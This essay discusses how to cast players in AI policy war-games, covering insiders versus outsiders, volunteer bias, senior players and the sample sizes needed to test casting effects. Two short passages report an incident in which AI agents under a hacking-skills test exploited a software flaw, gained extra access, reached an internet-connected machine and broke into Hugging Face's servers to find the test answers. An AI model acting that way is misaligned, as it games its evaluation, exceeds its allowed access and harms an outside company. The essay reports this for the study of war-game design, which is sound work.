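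Their reasons drew on knowledge of both AI and government. Competition with China might push the government to start a project, while tight budgets and a preference for private enterprise would hold it back. The government might also miss its chance, because AI could improve quickly without any event dramatic enough to make it act. To judge how likely that is, a player needs to know how fast AI research might accelerate and how long Congress takes to approve funding.

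## Recruiting people from AI companies, alignment teams and government

Few people know both how fast AI research might accelerate and how long Congress takes to approve funding. Recruiting insiders to play their own institutions is meant to put people who know one of these things at the same table as people who know the other.

### The argument for insiders

Players fill the gaps in a role sheet with their own knowledge and professional habits. *When the world's at stake*, an article in War on the Rocks, mentions institutional knowledge, professional beliefs that people may never state, and a tolerance for risk shaped by their careers. The argument for recruiting insiders is that someone playing a role from their own institution has its knowledge and habits, and so should fill the gaps more as the real decision-maker would, which reduces casting bias.

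Knowledge and habit almost certainly affect choices, but some insiders may lack the relevant knowledge. An engineer who trains models, for example, may never have attended a board meeting. The case for recruiting insiders also depends on an unstated assumption that they want roughly what the decision-maker wants.

Recruiting insiders should improve knowledge more than the other three parts of representativeness. A member of an alignment team knows how often the team's warnings turn out to be false alarms, and an official knows which departments have to approve an order. Insiders should also respect institutional limits better. Someone who has watched a general counsel block a plan will expect it to happen again, even if nobody in the game plays the general counsel. But insiders' goals may be no closer to the decision-maker's, because even longtime colleagues can disagree about whether to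 release a model. They also have no more at stake in a simulated crisis than other players do.

Insiders' knowledge of how a company works can make them better stand-ins for its head, but differences in their goals can cancel that benefit. In the earlier calculation, the real company head would wait for three more months of safety work 30% of the time, while players drawn from people worried about AI would wait 60% of the time. Suppose half of that gap comes from not knowing how a company works and half from worrying more about the danger. Insiders with the same worries as those players would wait 45% of the time, which is closer to the company head's 30%. But if the insiders are alignment researchers whose extra worry is twice as great, they would wait 60% of the time, and recruiting them would not make the game more accurate.

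### Staff who disagree with their leaders

Most insiders an organiser can recruit do not make the decisions the game is about. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust", according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Balesni believes it fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI denies this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), and says its investigation found a more serious breach than the researchers have described.

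Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but they can see that the researchers disagreed with their leaders. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their earlier public remarks. Korbak was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and Balesni thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. Either would have been an excellent choice to play OpenAI's alignment team, but it is doubtful that either should have played its chief executive.

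Even people who work directly for a leader can misjudge what the leader wants. In *Your boss, players and sponsor*, Downes-Martin (2012) recalls that the staff of a senior official who had commissioned a war-game told him the official's highest priority. He refused to continue until he had met the official, who flatly contradicted them. This is only one anecdote, but the staff had every reason to get the answer right.

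One argument for recruiting insiders is that staff and leaders sometimes agree. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Anthropic also supported the statement as a company, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. An Anthropic researcher playing Amodei in talks about an international agreement might therefore not have to depart far from their own views.

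But the statement asks only for the ability to slow down, and the signatories disagree about whether to use it. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he would rather have a plan than a panicked response to a crisis. In a war-game, Sawyer and Balesni might well make opposite choices about a pause, although both have worked at a leading AI company.

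A better answer to the objection is to choose insiders by how closely they have watched the decision-maker. A chief of staff, or a lawyer who attends release meetings, has a good chance of imitating a company head, even without sharing the head's goals. Alignment researchers can play the alignment team where it has its own seat, as in Montréal's *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, but they are a risky choice when one person has to play the whole company.

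### Loyalty and secrets

Insiders may portray their employer too kindly. In one game of Intelligence Rising, Microsoft secretly broke a treaty. A Microsoft employee might not have made that move in front of other people, even if they thought it plausible.

Downes-Martin cites three conditions present in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: the culprits thought they already knew the answer, their careers were under pressure, and nobody expected their experiments to be exactly reproducible. He is worried about the people who commission and supervise war-games, but all three conditions could also apply to an employee playing their own company. This matters even if the employee is honest, because people can easily believe that their company would behave well.

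In *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), a working group of experienced war-gamers wanted players to share the tastes and beliefs of the people they represent, and ideally to be the real decision-makers. This seems to conflict with the group's other advice, that a game's sponsor and other key stakeholders should play only Red, the opposing side, and never Blue, their own.

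The two recommendations are compatible if the organiser considers what each player stands to gain from the result. An official can represent a department well in a game about a pandemic, but should not play that department in a game that tests the official's own pandemic plan. OpenAI staff could reasonably play OpenAI in a game about Chinese policy. In a game about whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough, they would be more useful playing the people trying to get around those safeguards.

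Employees may also play unrealistically because they have secrets to protect. Someone who knows about an unreleased model may avoid any move that hints at it, and someone whose company is privately planning a pause may not dare to propose one in the game. To reduce this problem, organisers can use fictional companies or have the staff of one company play another. The second option loses some institutional knowledge, though probably not most of it, since the leading companies face similar investors, rivals and chip shortages. Former employees can speak a little more freely, but some left because they disagreed with the leadership and may portray it too harshly.

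Taking part may also be risky for the player. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, an independent group that investigated how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, that summer. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR (*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, The Indian Express, 2026). Balesni says the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies leaking anything. OpenAI replies that many of its researchers work productively with such organisations. Still, an employee who has followed the dispute might want written permission before joining an outsider's war-game. That would give the employer a say in who plays, and the employer may prefer people who will not embarrass it.

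Companies seem willing to take part when a government is the host. In June 2024 more than 50 AI experts from government and industry, including people from OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir, attended a four-hour exercise at a Microsoft office in Virginia, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). The American cybersecurity agency that ran the exercise did not reveal what incident was simulated. That secrecy may have made it easier for companies to take part, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how the players affected the result.

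### Who volunteers

Insiders who accept an invitation may worry about AI more than their colleagues do. When the public statement *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,386 signatures, Wang guessed that the signatories made up about 8% to 10% of the staff of leading AI companies. The rest did not necessarily disagree, because some may not have seen the statement or wanted their names on it. But people who sign a public statement about AI are probably also more willing to join a war-game about it.

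Suppose signatories make up 10% of staff and would delay a risky release 80% of the time when playing a company head, while their colleagues would delay it 30% of the time. Staff as a whole would then delay it 35% of the time. If signatories are five times as likely as their colleagues to accept the organiser's invitation, they will make up more than a third of the volunteers. The volunteers would then delay the release 48% of the time, 13 percentage points more than staff as a whole, even though all of them are insiders.

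Organisers can reduce this bias by inviting people by job, such as everyone who worked on a company's last three release decisions, and by recording how many decline. They can also ask volunteers a few questions about AI risk and compare the answers with an anonymous survey of staff. If the volunteers are much more worried, organisers can choose a more typical group from among them. This makes the players more like the company's staff, although a typical employee may still be quite unlike the company's head.

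### Senior players

Recruiting more senior people reduces the difference between players and the leaders they represent, but senior players can take over a game. Downes-Martin once watched a retired three-star officer redesign a war-game while it was under way, which seriously damaged the results for the serving four-star officer who had commissioned it. In an AI war-game, a famous founder might insist that no real company would ever face the scenario, and a nervous facilitator might rewrite it.

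Downes-Martin's solution is to "recruit, not invite" such people. The game's director meets them while the design can still change, explains the game's purpose and adopts any good ideas they have. They then have to agree to play the game as designed, and if they refuse, the director finds somebody else. If a senior player still tries to change the rules during the game, the director should object and, if necessary, stop play. If the director's superiors order the change, the report must describe it and its likely effects.

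The director's superiors and the sponsor can do similar damage, because they have power over the game but usually little skill in designing one. Downes-Martin advises the director to interview the sponsor in person for about an hour before designing anything, and to have funding that the sponsor doesn't control. The advice on funding would be difficult to follow for an organiser whose game about AI companies depends on money from one of them.

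He also argues that after years in management, senior people rarely do specialist work as well as they once did, even when they return to their old jobs, and that they tend to overestimate their control over events. He supports these claims with a book about leadership and a magazine article, so they are plausible but not well established. A real company head may have the same faults. A former founder who is overconfident and hasn't run an experiment for years may therefore represent a current founder rather well, but would be a poor choice to advise the other players on how AI models work.

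Well-known insiders also make people take a game more seriously, whether or not they make it more accurate. Downes-Martin and colleagues want the person who will use a game's results to recognise the players as experts, but they also warn that a game can appear valid and lead that person into a bad decision.

### When officials' knowledge goes out of date

A former official's knowledge of a president can go out of date within weeks. For example, a hypothetical president might dismiss the dangers of AI one month, set up a task force on them the next, and in the third accept the idea of some safeguards, provided they do not help China.

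An adviser who left the White House in the first month might play a president who refuses to discuss the danger, while one who left in the third might play a president who is open to a limited agreement. The president's decisions may have changed less than the tone did, since a leader who accepts some safeguards can still oppose strict rules. But a player who has half an hour to respond to a Chinese offer may have little except the president's tone on which to base a decision.

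Government procedures, such as the steps needed to approve an export ban, change much more slowly than a president's opinion of AI. A former official can therefore explain the procedures, and a short brief written in the week of the game can cover the president's current position.

Serving officials' knowledge needs less updating, and they can be recruited. Smith and colleagues recruited some from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. Most were civil servants, but some were political appointees or military officers. Shamir and colleagues also found enough senior officials for their European sessions.

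The main obstacle to recruiting these players is their limited time. The Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), written for the British armed forces, describes war-games as cheap to set up but time-consuming for decision-makers. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* notes that the best players are often overbooked and that flying them in for a short game is expensive. RAND's exercises last two hours and require no preparation, and the researchers scheduled them only for dates when they were confident of getting at least ten players with varied backgrounds. An organiser who asks for a whole afternoon and assigns reading will probably attract more retired officials than serving ones.

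### Seats that recruitment rarely fills

An organiser outside China has almost no chance of recruiting anyone from the Chinese leadership, and a sitting American president is nearly as hard to get. For the role of the AI system, there are no insiders to recruit. To play the two presidents, organisers can realistically choose from country specialists, former advisers and people working from written briefs.

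A country specialist is usually the best available person to play the Chinese president. Specialists can know which party bodies make a decision, which officials matter, and what the leader did in similar situations. But they rely largely on speeches, documents and past actions, because they rarely learn what leaders discuss in private. They also disagree with one another, so an organiser can ask two of them separately what the leader would do at the most important points in the scenario. If their answers differ, readers of the results should know that China's moves may have depended on which specialist played.

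Former advisers are more useful for playing the American president. They may remember how the president reacts to bad news and whose advice the president usually follows. Such people do agree to take part in war-games. *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, an online post, cites five exercises about an authoritarian candidate winning the presidency, organised by Barton Gellman of the Brennan Center for Justice. The 175 participants included veterans of the first Trump administration. An organiser should ask why a former adviser wants to take part, because someone who fell out with the president may play the president as a villain. For the Chinese president, the nearest equivalent is often a foreign diplomat who has negotiated with Chinese leaders but has seen only how they behave with foreigners.

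A written brief is the cheapest way to help almost any player represent a leader. A good brief would describe the leader's past decisions, the people who can block new ones, and what the leader probably does not know. But if the organiser writes the brief, any mistake in it will affect every game. When a game raises a question the brief does not cover, the player has to rely on personal opinion, so a brief works best alongside a specialist who can answer such questions.

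Some researchers are trying AI systems in such roles. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) evaluated one as the opposing state in a NATO crisis game set in the Arctic. Its choices warrant the same caution as those of any language model playing a leader.

To play the AI, the organiser wants someone who will think of many things such a system might do. People who test models for hidden misbehaviour are good candidates, and reports of real incidents can serve as their brief. For example, The Decoder summarises OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's models went looking for the answers to a test of their hacking skills. They exploited an unknown software flaw, gained extra access rights, reached a machine with an internet connection, and identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the answers.

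Even an expert can't plan like a superintelligence. An organiser could partly compensate by having two or three people play the AI together, giving them extra time and letting them see some of the other players' secret moves, but nobody knows how much of this help would be enough.

### An example with twelve seats

Suppose an organiser wants to explore the release decision from the earlier examples and can hold two games, a month apart. The cast might look like this:

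| Seat | Player in the first game | Adviser or brief | Change in the second game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the leading AI company | Former chief of staff at another AI company | Company lawyer | Swaps with the rival's head |
| Head of its alignment team | Alignment researcher from another company | Invented test results | Swaps with the AI system |
| Chair of its board | Former director of a technology company | Company lawyer | None |
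| Head of the rival company | Former AI company executive | Company lawyer | Swaps with the leading company's head |
| US president | Former White House adviser | Brief on the president's latest views | Swaps with the Chinese president |
| National security adviser | Former National Security Council official | Technical adviser | None |
| Head of the government's AI testers | Serving or former government tester | Technical adviser | None |
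| Leader of the US Senate | Former senior Senate aide | Brief on current bills | None |
| Chinese president | Specialist on the Chinese leadership | Brief by a second specialist | Swaps with the US president |
| Head of a Chinese AI company | Former employee of a Chinese technology company | Brief by a second specialist | None |
| European AI regulator | Former European Commission official | Summary of EU rules | None |
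| AI system | Researcher who tests models for misbehaviour | Reports of real incidents | Swaps with the head of the alignment team |

The American company seats go to people from other companies, or to former staff, so that nobody has to defend their current employer. The lawyer and the technical adviser have no seats of their own. They answer players' questions using only what the represented decision-maker could find out. If the real president tends to ignore technical advice, the player's brief should include that, and the player can ignore the advice too.

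In the first game, most players have roles as close to their real jobs as the organiser can arrange. In the second, six players swap roles, which is better for teaching. Elizabeth Bartels argues in *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (War on the Rocks, 2016) that people can learn an enormous amount from playing a role other than their own. For example, an alignment researcher who plays the AI may discover a gap in the tests they normally run.

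The swap also gives a rough idea of which decisions depend on the player. If the company waits in the first game and releases the model in the second, the organiser has a reason to study that decision further, but only weak evidence that the player made the difference. If each player would wait half the time, the two games would differ half the time by chance. The players also remember the first game, so the organiser should change some details, such as what the alignment team has found.

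The organiser should publish enough about the players for readers to judge them without being able to identify them. For each seat, this could include the player's type of experience, how recently they worked in a similar institution, and whether they have ever worked with the person they represented. The report should also include the briefs, how many people declined to play, who paid for the game, and any employer that had to approve a player. Bartels wants reports to explain a game's design and limitations, and CSIS calls for more openness about funding.

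So few people hold top jobs at AI companies that a job title alone can identify a player. Describing someone as a "former senior employee of an AI company, left within the past two years" is safer than "former chief of staff". Smith and colleagues published how many principals, staff and analysts took part in each run, but not which roles they played. Listing players' backgrounds by role would be more useful, because a former deputy secretary affects a game differently when playing the president than when playing the press.

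### Testing whether insiders help

Nobody has shown that recruiting insiders makes an AI war-game more accurate. *When the world's at stake* found that most of the supposedly analytical games it reviewed had too few runs and lacked adequate control groups, and that biases from players' backgrounds are hard to assess.

The most direct test would be to run the same game many times with insiders and many times with outsiders. Suppose outsiders playing a company head would wait in 60% of games and insiders in 30%. An organiser who wants an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% significance level, needs this many games with each cast:

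n = [1.96√(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84√(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7)]² / (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 42

In this formula, 0.45 is the average of the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With twelve seats and four hours per game, the organiser would have to fill 1,008 places across the 84 games and use about 4,000 hours of player time. Intelligence Rising took almost four years to reach 43 games. Lamparth and colleagues managed 48 teams, but their game had only two scripted moves. If the difference between the casts were 15 percentage points instead of 30, the organiser would need about 173 games with each cast.

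Short decision exercises are far more practical. Each participant reads a page describing one decision, such as whether to delay the release, and writes down what they would do in that role. With 42 insiders and 42 outsiders spending 20 minutes each, the exercise takes 28 hours of participants' time and has the same chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 30%. Busy officials can answer by email. The organiser could also give a written brief to a third group of 42 outsiders. If their answers were close to the insiders', briefing outsiders might be a good enough substitute for recruiting insiders for that decision.

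These exercises leave out the negotiations and group discussions that make a war-game different from a questionnaire. The Panalba experiments, in which people were more willing to withdraw a dangerous drug when they voted alone than when they met as a board, suggest that this omission can matter a great deal. The organiser could use the exercises to find the seats where insiders and outsiders differ most, then run fewer full games, changing the players only in those seats.

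A difference between the groups would show that casting matters, but not that insiders choose more like the real decision-maker. To test that, the organiser needs real decisions for comparison. The organiser could disguise past decisions by AI companies and governments, as Green disguised the Alltel takeover, and see which group more often chooses what the real decision-maker chose. Insiders are more likely to recognise a case, so the organiser should ask players afterwards whether they did and exclude answers from those who did. The organiser could also ask both groups to predict future decisions. Insiders should not predict their own employer's decisions, because they may know the answer and be unable to give it.

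Insiders can also judge how other people play their institutions. After a set of games, the organiser lists in plain language what each player did in a particular seat, leaving out names. Insiders who did not attend then rate how likely the real decision-maker would be to act that way, without knowing who played. If insiders' portrayals score no higher than outsiders', there is less reason to recruit insiders for that seat.

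The organiser should check that the raters could not tell which players were insiders. A rater guessing at random whether each of 20 players was an insider would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. A rater who does that well has probably noticed something in the lists, such as a technical detail that an outsider wouldn't know.

Raters may also make the same mistakes as the players. Alignment researchers may find a company head who is played as cautious convincing because they would like to work for someone like that. The organiser should include raters from a company's legal, finance and policy teams, who see other sides of its leadership. If the groups disagree about whether a portrayal is plausible, the organiser can ask each for a real decision that supports its view.
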